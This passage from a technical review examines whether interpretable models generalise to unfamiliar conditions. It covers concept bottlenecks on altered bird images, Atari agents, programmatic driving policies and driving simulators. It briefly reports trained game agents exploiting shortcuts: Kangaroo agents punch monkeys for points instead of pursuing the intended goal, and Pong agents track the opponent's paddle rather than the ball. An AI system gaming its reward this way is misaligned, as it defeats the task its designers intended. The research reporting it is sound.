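No such photographs exist, so Bader and colleagues had to generate the images. An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, their method averaged the two sets of corrections wherever they were similar, and it gradually relaxed this constraint so that the images could diverge. They kept only the image of the blue jay.

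The benchmark started with 33 species and 45 candidate attributes, which gave 1,485 pairings. One model generated 500 images for each pairing, a second model checked that the new attribute was visible, and the 50 images on which the second model was most confident were kept. Human checks then removed more pairings, leaving 38,400 images that cover 768 pairings and 32 attributes. Only 17 of those attributes are among the 112 concepts that bottleneck models usually learn, so the scores below cover those 17.

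The table shows how often each model reported the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped reporting the old one. The last column is the average of the two percentages. A concept embedding model, or CEM, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number.

| Model | New attribute reported | Old attribute no longer reported | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46 |
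| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66 |
| Independent bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95 |

On ordinary CUB photographs, the first two models had scored about 96% on the same attributes. Bader and colleagues stress that every concept model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is harsh because every image contained the attribute, so a model that always answered "no" would score zero. The separate networks almost always answered "no". Bader and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models may simply lean towards that answer.

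The average corrects for this bias, since a coin toss and a model that always answers "no" both score 50. By this measure, the CEM had learned something about the attributes, while the two standard bottlenecks did worse than chance. They still reported the old attribute in nearly half the images. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, one bottleneck gave exactly the list of concepts it had learned for blue jays, including "blue crown".

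Part of the fall from 96% may be due to differences between the tests. The earlier score came from real photographs and counted many absent attributes, which are easy to get right by answering "no". But people had little trouble with the generated images, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain most of the failure.

Bader and colleagues also found the problem in models pretrained at large scale. They asked CLIP and five similar models to choose among all the options for an attribute. The models picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 92% for people and 9.3% expected by chance. The models still picked the old attribute in 18% to 27% of cases.

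SUB scores concept predictions, not decisions, and there is no agreed correct species for a blue jay with a yellow crown. The results therefore do not show that an opaque network would act better. They are more relevant to the claim that named concepts make failures foreseeable, because a person who read "blue crown" on the screen would be misinformed about the bird in front of the camera.

### Recognising the species instead of the attribute

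The way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels probably explains this. Annotators had described each photograph separately and their answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept label correctly without examining the attributes themselves.

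Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. Mismatches occur when the relevant part of the bird is out of view, when males and females differ, or when the annotator made a mistake. A network that predicted only what was visible would therefore score about 82% against the species labels, but their bottleneck and CEM both scored about 95%.

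They also trained classifiers to name the species from each photograph's annotations, without the image. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while concept models that start from the image usually exceed 70%. The annotated concepts alone clearly do not account for the accuracy of those models. The models may still use their concepts, because a single annotator labelled each photograph, and an image can show shades and proportions that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

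To find where the extra information about the species comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained networks on the concepts only, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the network could use the whole image. This fell to 43% when each score could depend only on a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% at 17 pixels and 16% at 9 pixels. The smallest patches also made the concept scores less accurate, since a wing pattern doesn't fit into 9 pixels. At 33 pixels, concept accuracy was still 90%, compared with 96% for the whole image. Most of the extra information thus seems to have come from outside the local patch, though the networks may have differed in more than patch size.

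Even with small patches, the network often used the wrong part of the bird. With labels for each species, the score for a head concept peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but the score for a body concept peaked near the body in only 18%. The head is a good indicator of species, so the network also used it as evidence for wing and tail concepts. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

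The researchers also blurred the part of the image that a concept describes. The CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when a random area was blurred. The same blurring changed the CEM's choice of species in 19% of cases, and a person watching the concept scores would have had little warning of this.

This fits the results on SUB. If the score for "blue crown" depends mainly on whether the bird looks like a blue jay, recolouring the crown will not change it much. Better labels only partly solve the problem. In SUB, the independent bottleneck with labels for each photograph dropped the old attribute more often than the one with species labels, but it also detected the new attribute less often. Annotation errors may partly explain this. Another possible reason is that real blue jays always have blue crowns, so even perfect labels would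 not separate the crown from the rest of the bird.

Of the three conditions for transfer given earlier, correct reading is therefore the weak point here.

### Leakage poisoning

Leakage can make concept interventions less effective in unfamiliar conditions, where they should help most because the model makes more mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect *leakage poisoning*.

The problem starts with incomplete lists of concepts. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the concepts for CUB, a plain bottleneck classified 56% of the birds correctly, compared with 71% for an opaque network. Developers close such gaps with side channels, and in a CEM the lists of numbers serve as one. From the image *x* it computes two lists for each concept, *c*⁺(*x*) for "present" and *c*⁻(*x*) for "absent". It then mixes them according to the predicted probability *p* that the concept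 is present:

*ĉ* = *p* *c*⁺(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻(*x*).

Because both lists depend on the image, they can also carry details that no concept covers, such as leg length. With a quarter of the concepts, the CEM reached 74%, slightly better than the opaque network.

If an expert now corrects "red wing" to "present", the model sets *p* to 1 and *ĉ* becomes *c*⁺(*x*), which still depends on the image. For a clear photograph, *c*⁺(*x*) might be (2, −1), to use invented numbers, and the predictor has learned to handle such values. For a photograph full of specks, it might be (9, 6), far from anything in training. Even if the expert corrects every concept in the second photograph, the predictor still receives unfamiliar numbers.

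A plain bottleneck does not have this problem, because a correction replaces the concept's value with a constant, such as 1, regardless of the image. Once an expert has corrected all the concepts, a clear photograph and a speckled one of the same bird give the predictor identical numbers. Accuracy on clear and speckled photographs therefore converges to the same value as corrections accumulate. If the concept list is incomplete, that accuracy is low, because the constants contain no information about the missing concepts.

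Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for a model's accuracy after an expert corrects some of its concepts. The model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. A model that falls below this standard would be more accurate if it ignored the image and made the best use of those concepts.

Their own design, MixCEM, tries to use the side channel only when the image resembles the training data. It splits each list into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a remainder *r*(*x*), which depends on the image:

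*c*⁺(*x*) = *c̄*⁺ + (1 − *H*(*p*)) *r*⁺(*x*), and likewise for *c*⁻.

The entropy of the concept prediction, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), measures its uncertainty in bits. If the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of the remainder gets through. The share falls to 53% at a probability of 0.9, 3% at 0.6, and zero at 0.5. The researchers chose entropy because concept predictions were much more uncertain on speckled photographs than on clear ones. When the model is unsure, a correction selects little more than a fixed list, as in a plain bottleneck.

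Training also prepares the predictor to work without the remainder. One term in the training objective rewards correct answers based only on the true concepts and the fixed lists. Training also removes some remainders and replaces some predicted concepts with true ones, both at random. After training, the researchers calibrate the probabilities to reflect the model's actual uncertainty more closely.

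On ordinary photographs with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was as accurate as the CEM, at about 74.5%. For the main shifted test, the researchers added black and white specks to the images and simulated an expert who always knew the right concepts. They report the largest improvements on a collection of animal photographs with a tenth of its concepts, up to about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM, a version of the CEM designed to respond well to corrections. Of the models with a side channel, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard. It fell short on one collection and briefly on another, both with unreliable concept labels. The researchers report similar gains with blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

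The benefit was much smaller without an expert. With a quarter of the concepts and specks covering 5% of the pixels, MixCEM classified 29.7% of the birds correctly and the CEM 24.1%, compared with about 74% for both on clear photographs. When the bird-background test was repeated with incomplete concepts, MixCEM did better than the other models with or without corrections, and beat IntCEM by more than 10 percentage points after the expert had corrected every concept. With the full set of concepts and no corrections, a different concept model did better than MixCEM. Both models use fixed lists for their concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this makes spurious cues harder to exploit.

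MixCEM's safeguard depends on the model becoming uncertain when the input is unfamiliar. The model did become uncertain with specks, but a network can also be confidently wrong, as in Dietterich's experiments with new classes. If the encoder gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.99 for a person in a wheelchair, the safeguard leaves 92% of the side channel open. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that experts cannot correct a concept when the image is too degraded for them to recognise it. The gains came from a simulated expert who made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

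### Adapting the bottleneck after deployment

Another approach is to change the bottleneck itself when conditions change. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) observes that recent bottlenecks built on foundation models can match predictions made directly from the underlying features while conditions resemble training. After deployment in different conditions, they often do worse than those direct predictions, in which case using named concepts makes the system less robust.

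This seems to conflict with the tests by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in which concepts worked better than CLIP's full output. The choice of concepts may explain the difference. In their main test, they excluded concepts that described the surroundings, whereas a general list may include misleading concepts or omit useful ones.

The paper's method, CONDA, adapts the bottleneck during use. It can also add residual concepts, which capture information missing from the original list, and software then annotates them. Adaptation makes it harder to know whether trust in the model is warranted, because engineers tested the model before it changed. The paper leaves open which sets of concepts are sufficient for which changes in conditions, and how much of the lost accuracy adaptation can recover.

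### Standard and concept classifiers on the same altered images

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a standard classifier with a concept classifier built on the same pretrained network. They altered images using a generator, which turns a list of numbers called a *latent code* into a picture. One method added small random changes to the latent code, which alters the picture in ways that may not match any named attribute. The other flipped named concepts inside the generator, for instance from "red wing" to "no red wing", before it produced the picture.

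The researchers measured how often each classifier changed its prediction. The table gives some of the results for CUB, as percentages.

| Alteration | Standard classifier | Concept classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Latent change of 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Latent change of 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| Latent change of 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| One concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 |
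| Ten concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The concept classifier changed its prediction more often at all nine strengths that Zhang and colleagues tested. Each difference was statistically significant on its own, with *p*-values from 0.004 to 0.025. Because running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by nine, the next by eight and so on, without letting a later corrected value fall below an earlier one. Only the difference for five flipped concepts remained significant, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.032.

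Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated five random sets of 200 images as independent measurements when the sets could share images. The nine comparisons are also related, so their agreement in direction is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. The data provide no evidence that the bottleneck made predictions on CUB more stable, and weak evidence that it made them slightly less stable.

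The study measures the stability of predictions, which is only part of acting well. If five attributes of a bird change, it may look more like another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. A classifier that ignored wings and beaks would still score well.

The second collection, RIVAL-10, has ten easily distinguished classes and 18 attributes. Neither classifier changed more than 0.02% of its predictions under latent changes, and both changed about 6% when ten concepts flipped. Such an easy task can hardly reveal a difference between the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues made it harder by adding ten classes similar to the original ones. Under a latent change of 0.5, the standard classifier then changed 9.9% of its predictions and the concept classifier 7.4%. They conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar, if developers choose the concepts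 carefully.

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. Many species in CUB are also very similar, but the concept classifier was slightly less stable on that dataset. The advantage also depended on the underlying network. When they repeated the test with the ten similar classes on a different network, the order reversed, with 9.1% for the standard classifier and 12.2% for the concept classifier.

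The study has other limits. All the images came from a generator, and real photographs may give different results. The researchers kept only images on which both classifiers initially agreed, which excludes cases where one was right and the other wrong from the start. On CUB they used 15 concepts by default instead of the usual 112. They also added the concepts to an already trained network, so the results may not apply to bottlenecks that learn their concepts from the beginning.

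Random changes show what usually happens, but not what always holds. For a guarantee, Zhang and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the latent code many times and takes the most common prediction. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B. The most common prediction then provably stays the same for every change to the code smaller than

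*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, *R* is about 0.13. On CUB with this amount of noise, the average guaranteed radius was 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the concept classifier.

Neither classifier consistently held up better under deliberate attack. The concept classifier did better when an algorithm searched for the most damaging change to the latent code, but the standard classifier did better when the algorithm searched for the most damaging concepts to flip. Zhang and colleagues intended these attacks as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the two designs.

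They use such contrasts to explain why earlier studies disagree. Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottlenecks made classifiers more robust, and they measured the final predictions under weak to moderate attacks. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2023 that bottlenecks could make classifiers less robust, and they examined the concepts, which were often unstable under attack. Both findings can be true of the same model. If the predictor gives little weight to "red wing", an attack can switch that concept on without changing the predicted species. The prediction is then robust, but anyone using the displayed concepts to anticipate the model's mistakes has the wrong information.

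## Experiments on agents that use separated factors, objects or programs

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a driving or flying system acts many times a second, and each action affects what it encounters next. The agents in this section learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which they tried actions and adjusted their behaviour to collect more reward. Such an agent learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Researchers can make the policy's inputs readable, for example by supplying a list of objects, or make the policy itself readable by writing it as a short program.

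### Separated factors in images and on a robot

A disentangled representation should work well with unseen values of familiar factors, because a new colour, for example, should not change the numbers that track position. Results with images have been discouraging (*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, 2021).

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, studied a robot finger with three joints that moves a cube around a bowl-shaped arena. They first trained 240 encoders to compress each camera image *x* into ten numbers *z*, from which a second network rebuilt the image. Training maximised

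E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − β *D*(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution for the ten numbers, *q*(*z* | *x*), differs from *p*(*z*), a set of independent bell curves. A larger β strengthens this penalty and gives the numbers more structure, but the impossibility result described earlier means it cannot guarantee one factor per number. Half the encoders also received weak supervision, which encourages the factors to separate.

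The researchers then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies in simulation, some to reach the cube and others to push it to a target. The encoders had learned from cubes of eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of them. The researchers tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours new to both the encoders and the policies, on a ball instead of a cube, and finally on the physical robot.

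Many policies coped surprisingly well, even on the physical robot without further training. A test of the encoder, which Dittadi and colleagues had devised for an earlier study, reliably predicted which policies would cope. In this test, small networks learn to estimate each factor from the ten numbers, using images with only some of the cube colours. The encoder's score depends on how accurate the estimates remain for other colours. The test takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube.

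An encoder can score well on this test without using a separate number for each factor, because the small networks can combine all ten numbers. A good score therefore does not mean that a person could interpret the numbers.

### Game agents that receive a list of objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave agents named objects instead of unnamed numbers. Their agents, called SCoBots, play Atari video games through a series of bottlenecks:

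screen → objects → relations → action.

The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as class, position and size. The second applies functions that people selected, which calculate quantities such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third uses the results to choose an action. To build the third stage, the researchers trained a small neural network by trial and error and then fitted a decision tree to imitate it. A person can follow each decision through the tree. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag exceeded 15 pixels.

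After the same amount of training, the SCoBots roughly matched or beat pixel-based agents on all nine games. However, they did not have to recognise objects from pixels, because the researchers gave them nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory. Some also received extra human-designed rewards, which account for the largest gain, in the skiing game. SCoBots with these rewards scored −6,530 in that game, while SCoBots without them and pixel-based agents both scored −23,004, worse than random play.

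In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent based its moves on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their heights were 99.6% correlated. The ball's image also flickers, which made the opponent's paddle the steadier signal.

To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had not revealed the pixel-based agents' dependence on seeing the opponent. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents had learned to play as intended.

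The researchers then removed the opponent from the object list. SCoBots trained with the shorter list scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, where 21 is the maximum, compared with 17.2 for those whose list included the opponent. The SCoBots trained with the shorter list could also play against the invisible opponent.

The first SCoBots had readable features but failed in the same way as the opaque networks. The features helped people find the misleading cue, the opponent's paddle, and remove it. Removing the cue made the agents robust, and an opaque network that received only the ball and its own paddle could not have relied on the opponent either. Pong is also easy to inspect, since it has only three moving objects and a person can quickly see why the opponent's paddle is an unreliable cue.

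Delfosse and colleagues also tested whether agents need the named relations. Without them, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, but neural networks given the same objects did noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, which is hard for a tree that compares one quantity at a time. When 5% of objects were missing from the object lists and positions were typically off by a few pixels, the neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game but one.

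People can also use concepts to diagnose teams of agents. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, overwrote agents' concepts and measured how much the team's performance fell. Overwriting what an agent has inferred about its teammates lowers performance more when the agent coordinates with them than when it acts alone. This test can reveal a lazy agent even when the team scores well.

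### Altered Atari games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) created 50 variations on 16 Atari games by overwriting the game's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, because the software resets its paddle to the previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This is a new combination because a moving ball and a stationary paddle are both familiar, but the paddle normally follows the ball.

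The table gives some of the average scores for pixel-based agents and people. The human averages are rough because the minimum was only three players per game.

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
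| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Agents trained on the first three altered games did well, so those games were learnable. In Kangaroo, however, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. With the monkeys removed, agents scored zero even if they had trained on the altered game. The zero therefore shows that the agents had never learned to reach the joey, and is only weak evidence of how they handle novelty.

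Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the tests to 32 variations of 17 games and included object-based agents. They measured the change in performance as

[(*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)] / |*M* − *R*|,

where *M* and *M*′ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and *R* and *R*′ are the scores of random play. A standard pixel-based agent fell from 18 to −15 in Pong when the opponent stood still. Random play scores about −20 in both versions, so the change is (5 − 38)/38, or −87%. The same type of agent fell from 391 to 4 in Breakout when the player and ball turned red, and from 99 to −1 in Boxing when its own character did.

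Object-based agents generally did better. SCoBots' scores, normalised against expert human players, fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any agent. They fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games chosen for closer comparison. Colour changes had very little effect on object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

Part of this advantage comes from how the agents obtain their objects. Software that reads a ball's position from the game's memory will find the ball whatever its colour, but a car has to detect a cyclist from camera images, and an unusual colour may make that less reliable. The tests therefore show what an agent can do once other software has identified the objects correctly, and correct identification was the weak point of the image classifiers.

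IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a more complex network, also held up better than the others. Its score fell from 9 to 6 in the altered Pong and from 303 to 76 in the recoloured Breakout. Its average across the altered games remained above the expert human level, although it lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games. A different network or training method can therefore improve robustness without named objects.

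About 130 people played the same 15 games, and in 13 of them their scores rose from the original version to the altered one. The design favoured people somewhat. They always played the original first, for up to half an hour, and could keep learning during the altered version, while the agents' policies stayed fixed. They were also amateurs with more room to improve than, for example, an agent that already scored 99 in Boxing. But neither advantage explains why the agents' scores collapsed when a character changed colour.

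### Fitting a program to a neural teacher

When a policy is a readable program, people can inspect all of it. In 2018, Verma and colleagues introduced Neurally Directed Program Search, a method for writing such programs, and tested it in a car-racing simulator. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works.

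The programs consist of simple controllers and conditions for switching between them. A controller that aims for an engine speed *t* computes

*c*₁(*t* − *r*₁) + *c*₂ Σ(*t* − *r*) + *c*₃(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ is the latest reading of the engine speed, *r*₂ is the one before, and the sum runs over recent readings. The first term corrects the current error, the second corrects an error that persists, and the third damps rapid changes. One example program uses the constants 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44, on the simulator's scale, if the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

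The method searches for a program with the help of a teacher, an opaque network that can already drive. It records the teacher's actions in many situations and generates candidate programs by systematic search. It then tunes each candidate's constants so that its actions match the teacher's as closely as possible, and picks the tuned candidate that earns the most reward when driving the car. Finally, it tries small changes to that program, looking for versions that agree with the teacher and earn more reward.

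Verma and colleagues reported that the programs could complete laps on tracks absent from training, while the neural policies crashed. Their follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also found that programs crashed significantly less often on unseen tracks, but noted that their generalisation still left "much room for improvement". Decision trees did better than the neural policy but worse than the programs. Small trees are also readable, so something other than readability must explain the difference between trees and programs, perhaps the smooth corrections that a controller makes.

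### Neural policies with matched inputs and cautious rewards

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs owed their success on new tracks to slower driving. A policy that learns to race on an easy track may never learn to brake for a sharp bend. The reward in the simulator was

β*v* cos θ − |*v* sin θ| − *v*|*d*|,

where *v* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is its distance from the centre line. For a car that points straight along the track, this simplifies to *v*(β − |*d*|). With the original setting of β = 1, extra speed pays whenever the car is less than one unit from the centre. Rajabpour and colleagues changed β to 0.5, so that extra speed pays only within half a unit.

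The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds. Policies trained on G-Track-1 or Aalborg drove on the two tracks listed below their training track. The last column covers only the cautious networks that had learned to complete their training track.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
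| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

An opaque network can therefore generalise to these tracks if its reward encourages caution. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs that raced better on the training tracks would fail on new tracks too, so the programs may have generalised only because the search did not find better ones.

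But speed probably isn't the whole explanation. The programs drove G-Track-1 faster than the cautious networks did, yet all three programs finished both new tracks, while roughly a quarter to a third of the networks did not. The cautious networks were also hard to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and four of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, so the 100% in the table is based on four networks.

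The second comparison used Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves around and picks up markers. Earlier researchers had trained agents on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 × 100. Programs did better than neural policies, but the two sometimes had different information. A program could check only simple facts about nearby cells, such as whether the cell in front was clear, while one of the neural policies received the whole grid.

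Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same nearby facts and its own last action. The table shows average scores, out of a maximum of 1, on the large grids.

| Policy | Stairs | Maze | Top off | Four corners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with a memory, nearby facts | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
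| Simple network, nearby facts and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network, which had few inputs, matched or beat the programs on all five tasks, so a readable policy was unnecessary here. Restricting the inputs was not enough by itself, because a more complex network with a memory had the same restricted view and mostly failed, often without learning even the small grids. An agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which solves a maze of this kind at any size.

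The simple network's inputs are interpretable features, since anyone can check whether the cell ahead is clear. They helped because they left out everything that depends on the size of the grid. A person chose them, as with the objects in Pong, and human understanding most plausibly contributed to the result through that choice.

In the third comparison, a car had to leave a parking space between two others. The space was 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The programs were small state machines, with rules such as "drive forward to the left until the car in front is closer than 0.30, then reverse to the right". The programs succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, compared with 86% and 18% for the networks. The programs' success rate fell much less than the networks', but it was already much lower in training.

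The parking results are more favourable to programs, because a perfect training record indicated success in tighter spaces for programs but not for networks. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 training cases, and apparently the same two solved all 100 test cases. Six of the 15 networks also solved every training case, but none of them solved every test case. If all eight of these policies had been equally likely to pass the test, the chance that the two that passed would both be programs is 1 in 28. This is suggestive, but eight policies is a small sample, and the experiment was not designed to make this comparison.

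Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs should have a clearer advantage on tasks that need data structures that are hard for networks to learn. They built mazes with so few walls that following a wall fails and the agent has to remember where it has been. A system that repeatedly prompts a language model for better programs produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to explore. This program scored 1.00 on mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells, while a network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

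This was a single run, and the language model had presumably seen breadth-first search many times in its training data. The algorithm also jumps between distant cells, which an agent walking through the maze cannot do. The program's advantage came from its queue, and it would work equally well with random letters as variable names.

Programs are also easier to verify than neural policies. In the 2019 follow-up on racing, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, a standard solver took 0.49 seconds to verify a smoothness property of a program. A proof like this covers sensor readings that nobody has tested, so it could support trust in a policy after limited testing, as long as the sensors report the road correctly.

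## Driving and drone experiments under changed conditions

A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb gets a slightly unusual view of the road, which may lead to a larger error. *Closed-loop* tests capture this effect because the policy steers the car, whereas open-loop tests only compare its choices with a recorded drive. Most closed-loop tests of unfamiliar conditions take place in simulators, where a crash harms nobody.

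### Depth maps, object masks and liquid networks

Neural networks have steered vehicles directly from camera images since ALVINN in 1988. Other researchers have added representations that are more readable than pixels, such as depth maps, which record the distance to each point in the image, and object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to cars, people or road. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes some designs that feed these outputs to the policy and others that only train the network to produce them as an extra task. The driving decision need not depend on the outputs in the second kind of design.

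Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, 2019) tested agents in simulated city driving, off-road driving and a combat game. Some agents received only the camera image, and others also received depth maps, object masks and similar outputs. Those with the extra inputs learned faster, performed better and coped better with environments absent from training. The benefit remained when a network predicted the extra inputs from the image instead of getting them from the simulator.

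This is evidence that the maps helped the agents act better. But the maps added information as well as readability, because they came from either the simulator or a vision network trained on labelled images. A comparison with agents that saw only the image can't show how much each contributed.

A more recent planner, described in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026), relies entirely on a readable map. The map shows the surroundings from above in four layers: obstacles and their speeds, drivable road, the planned route, and places to stop. The planner learned from about 35 hours of simulated driving in the streets and roundabouts of Parma. In closed-loop tests, it collided in 3.75% of episodes in the areas it trained on and in 2.75% of episodes on motorways and in unseen parts of the city.

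Ceresini and colleagues partly credit the map, which leaves out colours and textures that vary between places. They also acknowledge that motorways have fewer difficult interactions, which explains why the unfamiliar episodes went slightly better. They did not test an opaque planner on the same roads, and the simulator produced the map without perception errors. The map doesn't label object types, so a wheelchair would appear as a moving rectangle. That may be enough for the car to avoid it, but not to predict an erratic path.

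In drone flight, the best-known claim concerns *liquid networks*, which are small networks whose neurons change continuously over time. Each neuron's state *x* follows an equation of the form

d*x*/d*t* = −(1/τ + *f*)*x* + *fA*,

where τ and *A* are constants and *f* depends on the network's current inputs and states. When *f* is large, the neuron reacts faster, so its speed of response adapts to the scene. Chahine and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, trained drones to imitate human pilots flying towards a target. They report that liquid networks kept working after drastic changes of scenery, and that the other networks they tested did not match this.

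Liquid networks are interpretable in the sense that they are small enough for a researcher to plot every neuron's activity during a flight and trace its connections. However, this doesn't establish what any neuron represents, and the layers that process the camera image remain opaque. The result is therefore stronger evidence for this kind of compact network than for features with known meanings.

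### Five factors, changed one to three at a time

A policy may also cope with changed conditions because it uses foundation-model features, whether or not those features are interpretable. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for this in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They used VISTA, a simulator that re-renders recorded real drives as the car's position changes. They described each test by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and other road users (cars or animals). The main policies trained on a rural road on dry summer days with cars, then drove in conditions that differed in one, two or three of these factors.

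The simplest policy was a fully connected network, in which every input affects every unit. The convolutional network detects local patterns, and the transformer relates patches across the image. In the last three rows of the table, a compact transformer took features from a frozen pretrained network as input, instead of the camera image. Besides CLIP, the researchers used DINO, which learned from unlabelled images, and BLIP-2, which learned to connect images to a language model. The figures are success rates in per cent, and the mean covers all the unfamiliar conditions.

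| Policy | Mean | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 36.9 | – | – | – |
| Convolutional | 40.4 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Transformer | 57.2 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 49.2 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Transformer with DINO features | 84.0 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.4 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

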